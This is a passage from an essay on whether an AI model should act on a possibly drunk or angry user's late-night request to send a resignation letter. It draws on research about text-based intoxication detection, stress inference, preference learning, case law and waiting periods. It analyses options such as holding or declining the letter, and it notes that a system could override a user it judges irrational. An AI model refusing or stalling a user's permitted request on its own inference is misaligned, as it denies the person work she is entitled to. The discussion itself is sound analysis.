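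The hashtags are also unreliable labels. They select people who know they are drunk and want others to know. Someone who is hiding her drinking, or hasn't noticed how much she has had, won't use the hashtag, and her tweets may be labelled sober. One tweet tagged #drunk described losing a bag "last night" and thanked God that the barman had found it. The classifier labelled it sober, which counted as an error, but the researchers acknowledge that the writer had probably sobered up by then.

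Maity, Mullick and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Psycholinguistic Behavior of predominant drunk texters in Social Media*, reported a much higher accuracy, 96.78%, on the easier task of classifying people rather than messages. They searched users' tweets for 61 words connected with drinking. Three of the researchers then read the results and kept the tweets that all three considered drunk. The 278 people with at least five such tweets were labelled "drunk texters". Most of the analysis compared them with 278 people who had never used any of the 61 words.

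A classifier can separate these groups well by learning who talks about drinking. Words about eating and drinking were among its most useful features. The researchers got similar accuracy when they compared the drunk texters with randomly chosen users, but people who often tweet about drinking would stand out from that group too. One of their examples reads "Alcohol and weed are like the mom and dad I always wanted", which a sober person could easily have written. They also found automated accounts that posted almost nothing but drunk tweets, and those tweets aren't evidence that anyone was drunk.

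Language models have made it easier to recognise what a message is about. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, found that these models can tell when an ambiguous slang word refers to opioids. The same ability would help an assistant recognise that a user who "hammered" a nail is not describing drunkenness, but it would not show whether a user who mentions wine has drunk any tonight.

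A proper test of detecting intoxication would compare a model's guesses with breath tests taken as people wrote. No such test appears to have been published for current language models. Panic has no equivalent of a breath test, so the best available check is what people say they feel at the time.

### Testing the guesses against what writers feel

In *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun, Kern and colleagues (2020) tested whether the words people use in conversation follow their changing moods. A small device recorded 30-second snippets of 185 students' daily lives for a week, and the students reported their feelings four times a day. The researchers counted emotional words with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that compares a text with fixed lists, such as words for anger or sadness. Psychologists have used it for this purpose for two decades.

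None of the lists of emotion words tracked how the students said they felt. If a student used more angry words than usual on Tuesday afternoon, that didn't reliably indicate whether she felt worse than usual. Talking more was a better sign of a good mood than using more positive words. Word lists also ignore context. The British Psychological Society notes that "pretty" is on the positive list, so "pretty terrible" contains a positive word.

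People who listened to the recordings did better than the program. Their ratings matched the students' own reports more closely for positive feelings (a standardised association of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match) than for negative ones (0.16). Tone of voice, which an assistant reading text cannot hear, may explain part of the listeners' advantage. But Sun and colleagues describe an earlier study of Facebook posts in which human readers detected feelings that the word lists missed, so text carries some information about mood.

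Typing may add little evidence of how a person feels. For *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, Carlier and colleagues (2022) recorded what young adults typed on their phones, how fast they typed and how often they pressed backspace. Ten times a day, the participants rated their emotions and could record a voice message about what they had been doing and how it had made them feel. Features of their typing and speech correlated only weakly with these ratings. The most consistent correlations came from the voice messages, but they reached only about 0.25, so a feature accounted for at most roughly 6% of the variation in an emotion.

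Language models can use context, so they should do better than word lists. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 social media users, who reported the emotions each of their own posts expressed. Five language models and several human readers then labelled the same posts. The researchers scored both groups using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a reader finds most of the writer's emotions and rarely names others. The models averaged 0.40, and the human readers about 0.30.

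Everyone did well when the writer used an explicit word such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly when a post lacked such words, came from the middle of a Reddit discussion, or used emotional language although the writer reported feeling neutral. The test was strict. It offered 27 emotions and counted mistaking joy for excitement as an error, which would hardly matter to an assistant looking for panic. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

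A newer model, GPT-5.2, did fairly well in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026). For 15 days, 279 South Korean call centre workers described their mood and stress aloud three times a day and rated their stress from 0 to 10. GPT-5.2 scored the transcripts for anger, time pressure and eleven other features. Background facts such as the workers' age, personality and symptoms of depression explained 13.2% of the variation in daily stress. Adding LIWC's word counts raised this to 16.9%, and adding GPT-5.2's scores instead raised it to 30.4%.

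The language model explained much more of the variation in stress than the word lists did, but more than two thirds remained unexplained. The average error in predicting a day's stress fell only from 1.6 points to 1.4. The workers' writing was also easier to assess, because they were answering a question about their stress in about a hundred words a day, whereas the woman at 2 a.m. might type a single line about her job.

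### What a warning means when few writers are drunk

Even a fairly accurate classifier for drunkenness can be wrong most of the times it raises a warning if few of the people whose messages it examines are drunk.

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of drunk writers and mistakenly flags 20% of sober ones. If 1,000 people write to an assistant on a weekday morning and 2% of them are drunk, the classifier flags 16 of the 20 drunk writers and 196 of the 980 sober ones. Only 16 of the 212 people it flags, or about 7.5%, are drunk.

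Now suppose that 1,000 people write late on a Saturday night and 20% are drunk. The classifier flags 160 of the 200 drunk writers and 160 of the 800 sober ones, so a flagged writer has a 50% chance of being drunk. The classifier is the same as before, and so perhaps is the message. In general:

chance that a flagged writer is drunk = (D × S) ÷ (D × S + (1 − D) × F)

D is the share of writers who are drunk, S is the share of drunk writers the classifier flags, and F is the share of sober writers it flags. The table applies the formula to the invented classifier and to the results on the 510 new tweets. Both base rates are invented.

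| Who or what reads the message | Drunk writers flagged | Sober writers flagged | Chance a flag is right if 2% are drunk | Chance a flag is right if 20% are drunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier | 80% | 20% | 7.5% | 50% |
| Classifier of Joshi and colleagues | 50% | 28% | 3.5% | 31% |
| Their human readers | 43.5% | 16% | 5% | 40% |

An assistant may also treat the hour as a sign of drunkenness, but it must count the hour only once. If the 20% already describes people who write late on a Saturday, the woman's writing then cannot further raise her chance of being drunk. Misspellings and repeated letters also overlap, since both may come from hurried typing, so together they are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

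Nobody seems to know what share of people who ask an assistant to send a resignation at 2 a.m. are drunk, which is the base rate that matters most here. It may well be higher than among people who ask for a recipe at that hour. But an assistant that assumed this without evidence would be close to inferring drunkenness from its own judgment that the decision is bad.

Some states, such as psychosis and mania, are far rarer than drunkenness. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts to help its chatbot recognise distress. The company estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Raicu reports in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*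 puts the number of users at 560,000 of more than 800 million each week. The company also estimated that 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

If the invented classifier examined 800 million people to find those 560,000, it would correctly flag 448,000 and wrongly flag about 160 million. About one flag in 360 would be right. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one person in 1,800. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to do the same calculation for its own system. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports error rates, but the company built those tests around cases that were difficult for its models and warns that the rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

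The prevalence figures are also based on possible signs in people's messages, so they include some people who are well and miss those who are ill but write normally. Some laws nevertheless require chatbot providers to look for signs of suicidal thoughts. Even a small chance of an emergency can be worth a mild response, such as giving someone the number of a crisis line.

### Whom a classifier misreads

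An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of writers. In the larger set of tweets that Joshi and colleagues studied, spelling mistakes were the most informative stylistic feature for detecting drunkenness. But people with dyslexia and people writing in a second language also make such mistakes when sober, and a spelling checker may mark ordinary dialect words as errors. The classifier is likely to mislabel sober people in these groups as drunk more often than other sober writers, but the researchers did not test it on these groups, so how much more often is unknown.

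Suppose the hypothetical classifier wrongly flags half of sober writers with dyslexia instead of a fifth. If 2% of writers with dyslexia are drunk, the chance that a flag is right falls from 7.5% to about 3%. More seriously, the sober writers who get flagged would repeatedly face extra questions about requests that other people's assistants carry out at once.

The closest evidence on group differences comes from the study of social media posts. Human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, compared with 0.28 for readers who differed in at least two of these. The gap is small, but it suggests that people read strangers unlike themselves slightly less well. Li and colleagues had too few people in each group to show which groups readers misjudge most. Telling the language models the writer's age, gender and race barely improved their answers.

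Dictation can hide signs of intoxication or create false ones. Speech software can spell a drunk person's words correctly and drop the slurring, or mishear a sober person and produce nonsense. Carlier and colleagues found so many mistakes in their automatic transcripts that they corrected every one by hand, though speech software has improved since then. People also choose different words when they speak. *Fabla*, a study of a voice diary app, found that spoken and typed entries differed in length, negations and emotional words, and that the differences depended on the question. A classifier trained on typed messages may therefore misjudge dictated ones.

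Jokes, fiction and quoted messages can mislead a reader who takes words at face value. A novelist may ask for help with a drunk character's speech, and a nurse may paste in a patient's frightened message to ask how to answer it. Current language models can often recognise such cases if the conversation gives enough context, but a single line without context is harder to judge. In one tweet, a drunk writer joked that the national dress of Ireland was one's own vomit and then added that his family was lovely. The human readers recognised that he was drunk, but the 2016 classifier did not.

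Many drunk people also write normally. Neither the classifier nor the readers identified a tweet that asked "Will you take her on a date?", although its author had marked it as drunk. One of the drunk texters in Maity's study boasted that his spelling had been "pretty on-point considering how drunk I've been tonight", and nothing else in his tweet showed that he was drunk. Automatic correction now fixes most people's spelling before they send anything, including when they are drunk.

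An assistant could compare a message with the same person's earlier ones, which would at least stop it from treating a dyslexic user's ordinary spelling as a warning, but this works better for some people than for others. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives of Adolescents* describes a separate model for each participant, and these models predicted emotions closely for some participants and poorly for others.

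### Asking the writer

The woman knows how much she has drunk, how long she has been awake and whether she wanted to resign before tonight, so an assistant can ask her. Asking also lets her correct a mistake, which she can't do if a classifier silently marks her as drunk.

Some of the evidence for reading people's states from their language also supports asking them how they feel. The call centre workers produced the words that GPT-5.2 scored when they were asked to describe their stress. In Carlier's study, people's voice messages answering a question about their feelings were more informative than typing collected in the background. *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales* describes an experiment that changed people's moods by exposing them to different urban environments. Analysing their own descriptions of how they felt detected the changes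 more accurately than rating scales did. So an open question such as "What happened today?" may be more useful than asking the woman to rate her anger out of ten.

Carlier and colleagues note several drawbacks to asking people how they feel. Frequent questions are a burden, bored people answer carelessly, thinking about an emotion can alter it, and people like to present themselves well. Most of these problems come from asking ten times a day and would matter much less if someone were asked only once, before resigning. But a drunk person may still be too embarrassed to admit being drunk. She may also misjudge her own state, like the volunteers who slept six hours a night and felt only slightly sleepy.

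A test of ability can check for impairment without relying on what a person says about her own state. In 2008 Google offered a Gmail feature called Mail Goggles, which made people solve arithmetic problems before they could send email on weekend evenings. Users had to switch it on, so Google did not need to detect who was drunk. But the result also depended on how good someone was at arithmetic, so a drunk person could pass and a sober person could fail.

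If the woman replies that she has had six glasses of wine and is furious with her manager, the assistant learns more than any of these classifiers could have inferred from her request. It learns much less if she replies "I'm fine, just send it", because she might type that drunk or sober.

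## Telling a passing state from a settled disposition

Even if the woman admits that she is drunk and furious with her manager, her wish to resign may still be a settled one, since drunk and angry people still want most of the things they wanted that morning. To find out, the assistant has to consider what she has wanted on other days and what she says once she is calm.

### Four kinds of evidence

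A wish is more likely to belong to someone's settled disposition if it recurs when she is sober or calm, fits plans she has already made, comes with reasons and survives a delay. All four signs can mislead. For example, suppose two women are drunk and both really want to leave their jobs. One has meant to resign since March but needed a drink to do it. The other loved her job until her father died last month, and she no longer wants to spend her life on quarterly accounts.

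| Evidence | Has meant to resign since March | Changed her mind about work last month |
|---|---|---|
| The wish recurs when she is sober | Yes, at least in the March draft | Barely, because it is new |
| It fits her plans | Probably, if she has been saving money or looking at other jobs | No, because she made most of her plans before the change |
| She can give reasons | Yes, and she has had them for months | Yes, if she can explain what changed |
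| It survives a delay | The wish does, but her courage may not | Yes |

Recurrence is probably the best evidence of a settled disposition, as long as the occasions differ. If a woman announces over wine every Friday night that she is quitting and never mentions it otherwise, the wine could explain every announcement, but it wouldn't explain her also saying it on a Tuesday morning. A real change of mind may be new, though, so the lack of earlier signs should count for little when something as serious as a death has recently happened.

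Plans take effort and often money, so they are less likely than a remark to express a passing mood. A two-year lease near the office suggests that a woman meant to stay in her job when she signed it. If her father has died since then, the lease is much weaker evidence of what she wants now, and the assistant should look at what she has arranged since the funeral.

Someone's reasons are better evidence of a settled disposition if they also cover the drawbacks. Drinkers may dwell on a goal's attractions, so a drunk woman who mentions her six months' savings has given better evidence than one who mentions only freedom. But an assistant that treated silence as a sign of impairment would favour people who are good at explaining themselves.

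The woman who wrote the March draft may well tell the assistant at nine not to send the letter. Anyone who wants to know why has to ask her, because she may have given up the wish to leave ("I don't want to leave") or may only be frightened again ("I can't face it").

### Whether a resignation was "really intended"

Employment judges face a similar question when someone resigns in a temper and then wants the job back. The main English case is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023), which a judge in the Employment Tribunal's *Tony Nixon v Burslem Snooker Hall Ltd* later called the leading authority.

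Mr Omar supervised sessions at an advice centre and was helping his father care for his mother, who had dementia. His employer said he resigned on 3 February 2020 over a letter about his timekeeping, and again two days later. Both times his manager told him to calm down and refused to accept his resignation. On 19 February, when she asked about his holiday dates, he swore at her and used words of resignation. The employer said she accepted this time.

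That afternoon the two of them met the chief executive. Omar said they all agreed that he and his manager could keep working together, but the employer disputed this. At his next shift the chief executive told him that his manager could no longer work with him and that his resignation would stand. Omar emailed to retract it two days later, but the employer refused. A tribunal decided that he had resigned.

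Judge Stout allowed Omar's appeal and ordered a new hearing, because the tribunal had not established what he said on the 19th, how he seemed or what happened at the later meetings. A resignation takes effect if a reasonable bystander in the employer's position would think the employee used words of resignation and "really intended" them. The employee must appear to mean it and to be in his right mind, though his decision may be quite unreasonable. Anger, immaturity, mental impairment or pressure from others can show that he didn't really intend to resign, but employees have resigned effectively while angry or depressed.

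An employee who really intended to resign cannot withdraw the resignation unless the employer agrees. Tribunals therefore have to distinguish employees who never really intended to resign from those who did and then changed their minds. Judge Stout admits that the line is very fine, since even an employee who never really intended to resign probably meant the words as he spoke them. In an earlier case the Court of Appeal described such an employee as one whose "mind was not in tune with his words".

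What an employee does after resigning can help show whether the resignation came from a passing state or a settled disposition. UK Labour Law Blog (2024) points out that Omar did not leave at once and came to work as usual on his next working day, although by his own account he had said he was "done" with the organisation. But the longer an employee waits before retracting, the more likely it is that he has simply changed his mind. In an earlier case, *Denham*, an employee resigned while stressed and depressed, and his resignation took effect even though he withdrew it over the weekend, before the personnel department had read his letter.

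Omar's two earlier resignations support either side. They may show that he says "I resign" when angry without meaning it, or he may have meant it each time and then changed his mind with his employer's consent. Judge Stout called the case finely balanced. Three outbursts in three weeks, like the announcements every Friday night, are weak evidence of a settled wish if he was angry each time.

The test only partly applies to an assistant, because it also has to protect an employer who takes an employee at his word. The employee's private intentions are irrelevant to it unless he communicated them. If the woman never showed anyone her March draft, it would not help her manager prove that she meant tonight's letter, but it may be the best evidence her assistant has. Nobody has relied on tonight's letter yet, so the assistant need not treat a change of mind at nine as too late.

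Judge Stout also says that a written resignation normally shows more thought than a spoken one. That was a fair assumption when people had to compose their own letters, but it is weaker if an assistant wrote the woman's letter.

### How far the will to live moves

In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) measured how much the wish to go on living varies. They asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care, aged 31 to 89, to rate their will to live twice a day by marking a 100-millimetre line. All the patients were well enough in mind and body to take part.

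The ratings were usually stable. The median change was less than 10 millimetres, whether the ratings were taken 12 hours or 30 days apart. Each patient's largest change averaged 33.1 millimetres over 12 hours, 35.8 over a day, 48.8 over a week and 68.0 over 30 days. So a typical patient usually felt much the same from morning to evening, but at least once their rating moved by about a third of the line's length within 12 hours.

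The largest change is an extreme value, and some of it may reflect careless marking. A low rating is also not a request to die. Still, a doctor who spoke to a patient only at her lowest point could badly misjudge what she generally wanted. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being best predicted the ratings, and their relative importance changed over time. A doctor who hears a breathless patient say she has had enough therefore has good reason to treat the breathlessness and ask again that evening.

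Some changes in the will to live last. Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, asked 107 patients in Portugal and Spain to rate their will to live once a day for 30 days, then fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings. Will to live was consistently high in about 54% of patients, moderate in 17% and low in 4%. It declined over the month in 22% and grew in 3%.

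A straight line smooths out short swings, so even the patients in the stable groups may have had terrible afternoons. But it distinguishes a bad day from a trend, which a single conversation cannot do. If a patient's will to live has fallen steadily for three weeks, her cheerful answers from the first week no longer describe her. That fall may also be a reasonable response to a worsening illness, so a doctor shouldn't assume that the earlier answers were the true ones.

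### Working backwards from choices to preferences

Computer scientists have tried to infer people's preferences from their behavior. The simplest method assumes that people choose what they prefer, apart from random mistakes. A smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day would then seem to have no real wish to quit. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) instead built systematic errors into their model of the person in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

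One of these errors is hyperbolic discounting, a form of the delay discounting described earlier:

felt value = actual value ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1 and delay is measured in days. A person choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days compares felt values of about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, the felt values are 100 and 55, so she takes the $100.

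To infer preferences, the program considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how impatient they are and whether they foresee their own lapses. It then asks how likely each of them would be to make the choices it has observed:

probability of a person, given the choices ∝ probability of the choices, given that person × prior probability of that person

In one example, someone has lunch at a doughnut shop on two days. On the third, she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop and eats at a vegetarian café. A program that doesn't account for temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a random mistake. A program that does account for it assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, because someone who simply liked doughnuts would have had no reason to take the detour.

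The researchers showed the same three lunches to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café. That is close to the program's answer, but the margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. The example still shows why an assistant shouldn't just count requests. If the woman has typed "I quit" on two drunken nights but once, while sober, asked the assistant to ignore such messages, the sober request may be better evidence of what she wants than the other two.

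But Evans and colleagues define a person's preference as the value she places on a meal before impatience distorts it, so their program treats the temptation of a nearby doughnut as an error. Someone else might say that she likes salad from a distance and doughnuts close up, and that neither preference is more truly hers.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The choice between such descriptions cannot come from the data, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things. One is the reward, meaning what a person wants. The other is the planner, meaning the way she turns her wants into actions, including all her biases:

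behaviour = planner(reward)

An observer sees only behaviour, and any behaviour can be explained by any reward (what a person wants) if it is paired with the right planner (how the person turns wants into actions). Suppose the woman goes to work every day. She may want to keep her job and act sensibly, or she may equally want to lose it and always do the opposite of what would achieve that. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, so it predicts the same behaviour as the first. She may also want nothing at all and simply go to work. Watching her for longer does not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

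We cannot rule out the second and third descriptions, absurd as they are, by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By that measure, reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the length, and the description on which she wants nothing is among the shortest of all. They also argue, without strictly proving it, that a sensible description would have to be longer because it must specify a great many human biases. Simplicity would fail to rule out the absurd descriptions even without this last claim.

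People nevertheless judge one another's wishes every day and often agree. They can do so because they share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. One example is that people judge their careers better sober than after six glasses of wine. This assumption is sensible, but an assistant could not have learned it only from observing how people behave when they drink.

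The assistant needs another assumption to interpret the March letter, because the woman behaves differently drunk and sober, and either state might distort her choice. It will conclude that she wants to stay if it regards the wine as the distortion, and that she wants to leave if it regards her fear of her manager as the distortion. Two assistants with the same complete record of her life could disagree without either misreading it.

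Asking her helps only if we also assume that people usually know what they want and say so. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### What a long memory adds

An assistant with a long memory could find the March draft, the lease and the Tuesday morning complaint within seconds, which few friends could do. To use them properly, it also needs a record of the circumstances of each. If it stores only "user wants to leave her job (five mentions)", it can't tell whether she said so on five drunken Fridays or on five ordinary mornings.

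*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from long records of their computer use. The system turns screenshots into plain observations. A language model then groups each day's observations into possible motives, and groups those again across days. This automates the recurrence test, because motives that recur on several days and in different settings count as more enduring, while the rest stay attached to a particular context.

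Nine people rated statements about themselves from this system and from an older one that mostly reports facts, on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the new system's statements much more revealing (1.17 against −0.37) and slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. In a second test, 12 other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. They rated actions based on the inferred motives as better at addressing their underlying needs than actions based only on facts about the task (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7), and just as useful immediately.

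These samples are small, and people can find a plausible statement about themselves accurate when it isn't. The system's mistakes are more instructive. It observed one student only during her spring break, and she said its statements described who she was at that moment, not how she saw herself. An assistant that began watching the woman in the last week of the quarter might conclude that she hates her job. The system also told a man that cooking with friends was harming his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't see this as a problem. The system had observed his behaviour correctly but added a value judgment he didn't share.

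A long memory can also give the past too much weight. Eleven years of contented messages would outweigh the one month since the second woman's father died, even though that month describes her better. More records make an assistant surer of who she used to be, and it may then resist a real change as though it were a passing mood. Another danger follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's setup. If a system's only goal is to satisfy the preferences it has inferred, and it judges the person irrational, it can often meet that goal better by taking the decision away from her.

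### Endorsement and its influences

One way to avoid relying on an inferred motive is to let the woman judge it herself. She reflectively endorses a wish if she thinks it over calmly, with the relevant facts in mind, and stands by it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) make reflective endorsement one of their aims for AI systems. They argue that a person has several layers of preference, from passing urges through practical goals to commitments and values, and that all of them change over time. An assistant should therefore consider both how it influences those changes and whether it satisfies what she wants now.

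The assistant may have produced the endorsement itself. Kanwal and Tran stress that asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences. People judge a medical treatment more favourably, for example, when they hear how many patients survive than how many die. Making a choice also tends to make people value what they chose more and what they rejected less, mostly when they were unsure to begin with. The woman may decide by lunchtime that resigning was brave if the assistant sends the letter, or that staying was wise if it holds the letter back. She would thank the assistant either way, so her thanks would be poor evidence that it had understood her correctly.

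The same problem affects *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025). Its system shows people examples of an agent's behaviour and asks, for instance, whether it is respectful. A language model then guesses which features they care about, suggests others they might consider and invites them to reply. In two studies with 30 people in total, the system was 9–12% more accurate at predicting their judgments with this dialogue than without it. But participants made the test judgments after the dialogue, so the gain could have come from helping them express values they already had or from giving them new ones.

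The objection is weaker than it seems, since friends, employers and newspapers also shape what people endorse. If any outside influence disqualified an endorsement, no endorsement would count. Whether an endorsement counts depends on how the influence worked. Under the historical test of autonomy described earlier, this means considering whether the woman would still stand by her answer if she knew how the assistant had led her to it. She probably would if it had reminded her of a bonus due next month, but she might not if it had chosen its reminders to keep her in the job.

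An endorsement is also better evidence if some of it comes from outside the conversation, such as something she wrote before the assistant made any suggestion or a talk with her sister. The assistant can help by presenting what it remembers fairly. Suppose its records contain the March draft and a message from June in which she said she would miss her team. Both are genuine, so it should show her both. If it shows her only the draft at nine o'clock, she is more likely to send the letter, and if it shows her only the message, she is more likely to stay.

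## Choosing between acting, asking, delaying and declining

Showing the woman both her March draft and her June message at nine o'clock helps only if the letter is still unsent by then. The assistant therefore has to decide at 2 a.m. what to do with the letter, and sending it or refusing are not the only options.

Mill's example of an unsafe bridge shows how limited an intervention can be. In *On Liberty*, he says that if there is no time to warn a man, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". Stopping him again once he knows the danger would overrule his decision. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thinks only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others should warn him and let him cross. He makes an exception for children, the delirious and anyone in a "state of excitement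 or absorption" that prevents full reflection. The woman may well be in such a state tonight, but Mill doesn't explain how much interference the exception allows.

Mill accepts warning labels on poisons, since no buyer could want to be unaware that the bottle is dangerous. To deter murderers, he would also allow the law to make sellers ask what the poison is for and write down the answer. But he rejects a rule that every buyer must bring a doctor's certificate, because it would make honest purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible.

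### Five responses to the letter

The least intrusive response is to send the letter at once. This gives the woman the deference a competent adult can normally expect, and for the noodles it is the only sensible response. If sending the letter was a mistake, the assistant will probably find out, because she will wake at seven and ask how to get it back. The assistant will miss only the cases where people are too embarrassed to mention the mistake.

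The assistant could also take an action she can reverse. It might schedule the letter for five to eight and tell her how to cancel it, just as it might book a refundable fare or move files to a folder instead of deleting them. She gets nearly what she asked for, and nobody has to decide whether she is drunk. But this protects her only if she remembers to cancel, and most of the intoxicated emergency patients described earlier forgot even answering a questionnaire. Her forgetting would be hard to detect, because she would also do nothing if she were happy with the letter.

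A question is slightly more intrusive. The assistant could ask, "Your manager will see this at eight, and you would need his agreement to withdraw it. Send it now?" Like Mill's label, this supplies the fact that matters and leaves the decision with her. It fails if she agrees without reading. If users say yes within a second, as quickly when sending a resignation as when ordering noodles, they are probably not reading the question. The assistant should ask only once, because repeating the question after a clear answer puts pressure on her. Even one question can influence her, especially if it dwells on the danger.

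Holding the letter means writing it, saving it, telling her that it hasn't been sent and asking her again at nine. Of the five responses, only this one lets her decide later, in a different state. It fails if she has a deadline, or if she has wanted to send the letter since March and needed tonight's courage to do it. If nobody mentions the draft again, that could mean holding it was a mistake or that it was the right choice.

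Finally, the assistant could decline to send the letter at all. The woman's temporary impairment is a weak reason to do this, because the refusal would still stand after the wine had worn off by lunchtime. Declining makes more sense when a request would seriously harm someone else, or when it puts the writer's life in danger and she needs help. If the assistant is wrong to decline, the woman may send a clumsier letter from her phone or give up a sensible plan, and the assistant is unlikely to find out. People who expect a refusal stop asking, and the company may mistake the drop in late-night requests for a success.

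### What a wait does to a decision

The case for delaying assumes that people decide differently after a wait. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) tested this with 122 online workers, who divided a set of dull tasks between two one-hour work periods. Putting tasks off usually meant doing more of them in total. When people chose straight away, 46% of their choices put all the work in the first period. When people had to wait an hour between learning about the choice and making it, 73% of choices did.

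Another group waited for the same hour but learned about the choice only at the end, and they chose much like the people who had not waited. Waiting therefore seems to help by giving people time to think about a particular decision. In a laboratory version with 72 people, those who had waited put more work first, as before, but they did no better on unexpected puzzles designed to detect hasty thinking.

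Imas and colleagues also gave 258 customers of a grocery in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a coupon for flour. It was worth one bag on the first day they could use it and one more each day after that, up to five. A quarter of the customers who could use the coupon right away redeemed it on that first day for one bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day before they could use it.

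These people were deciding about chores and flour, and the experiments did not make them drunk or frightened. For the woman, a night's delay should also let the alcohol wear off, which the experiments did not study. But they do suggest that the assistant should tell her what she will be deciding at nine, including whether her manager would have to agree to a withdrawal, because "Ask me tomorrow" alone gives her nothing to think about.

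### Waiting for a gun

Many American states have made people wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared states that changed these laws between 1970 and 2014 with states that did not. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides. The figure was the same for the 1990s alone, when a federal law forced 19 states to introduce a wait. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, so would-be killers apparently did not just switch weapons.

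The researchers could not account for everything that differed between states, such as changes in policing, but the agreement between the two estimates makes a real effect more likely. The policy has the advantage that everyone waits, so nobody has to identify the angry buyers. An assistant that held every resignation letter until morning would also avoid guessing who was drunk, but it would delay everyone who was sober.

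Homicide is a poor comparison for the letter, though, because the main victim is somebody else. Suicide is a closer comparison, but the results for it are weaker. Waiting periods were associated with 7–11% fewer gun suicides, but this result did not hold up in models that included a separate long-term trend for each state. Some of the analyses also suggested that a few people used other methods instead.

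The homicide figures also don't show that anybody changed his mind. A man who collects his gun on Friday may be as angry as he was on Monday but find that his intended victim has left town. Whether the wait calmed him or merely obstructed him doesn't matter for preventing murder, but that distinction matters a great deal when someone wants to resign.

### Changed minds and obstruction

South Korea's divorce law offers a way to separate the two. Until 2005, a couple who both wanted a divorce could usually get one within a day of filing. Family courts then began, at different times, to impose waits of one to three weeks. In 2008 a national law extended the wait to three months for couples with young children and one month for others. Lee (2013), in *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce*, found that the waits significantly reduced divorces but had no significant effect on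 the number of couples who filed.

An earlier draft, *Projection Bias in Divorce* (Lee 2010), uses filings to distinguish two ways the wait could reduce divorce. If it worked mainly by making divorce more troublesome, some couples would not file at all, and others would hurry to file before the rule began. If it worked by letting people reconsider, just as many would file but fewer would go through with it. In that draft, divorces fell by about 4.7% while filings held steady, which fits the second explanation better. Filings did rise by about 4% in the two months before a court introduced its wait, so some couples evidently saw it as an obstacle.

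Wie and Kim (2015), in *Between Calm and Passion*, add that the wait increased the number of couples who cancelled their filings. A cancellation is better evidence of a change of mind than an unfinished case, because the couple has to act to cancel. It is not proof, since people also cancel because they are worn out or because something new happened during the wait.

The draft also reports that the longer national wait reduced divorces by about 20%, but some of that drop may be delay. The data end roughly half a year after the law took effect, and a three-month wait would push many divorces past that point even if every couple still divorced.

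A couple who stay married because of a waiting period are not necessarily better off. Wong (2021), in *Can't Wait Any Longer?*, found that cutting much longer divorce waits to eighteen months or less raised remarriage among older people in American states. Remarriage can be an important way for older women to recover financially from a divorce, so the years of waiting were a loss for them. Korean judges could shorten or waive the wait in cases such as domestic violence, and any delay an assistant imposes needs similar exceptions.

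The company behind an assistant could apply the same reasoning to letters that the assistant holds overnight. Some people will send theirs at nine, some will say they no longer want to, and the rest will never mention the letter again. If the company assumed everyone in the last group had changed their minds, it would count the frightened woman with the March draft as a success. It would be more honest to ask that group what happened, and to check whether users had started sending their resignations some other way, much as the Korean couples filed early.

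### Rights that few people use

Consumer law usually keeps the decision reversible by letting the contract take effect and giving the buyer a few days to cancel it. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a survey in which researchers telephoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home-improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35% said that buyers never used it and another 29% said fewer than 1% did.

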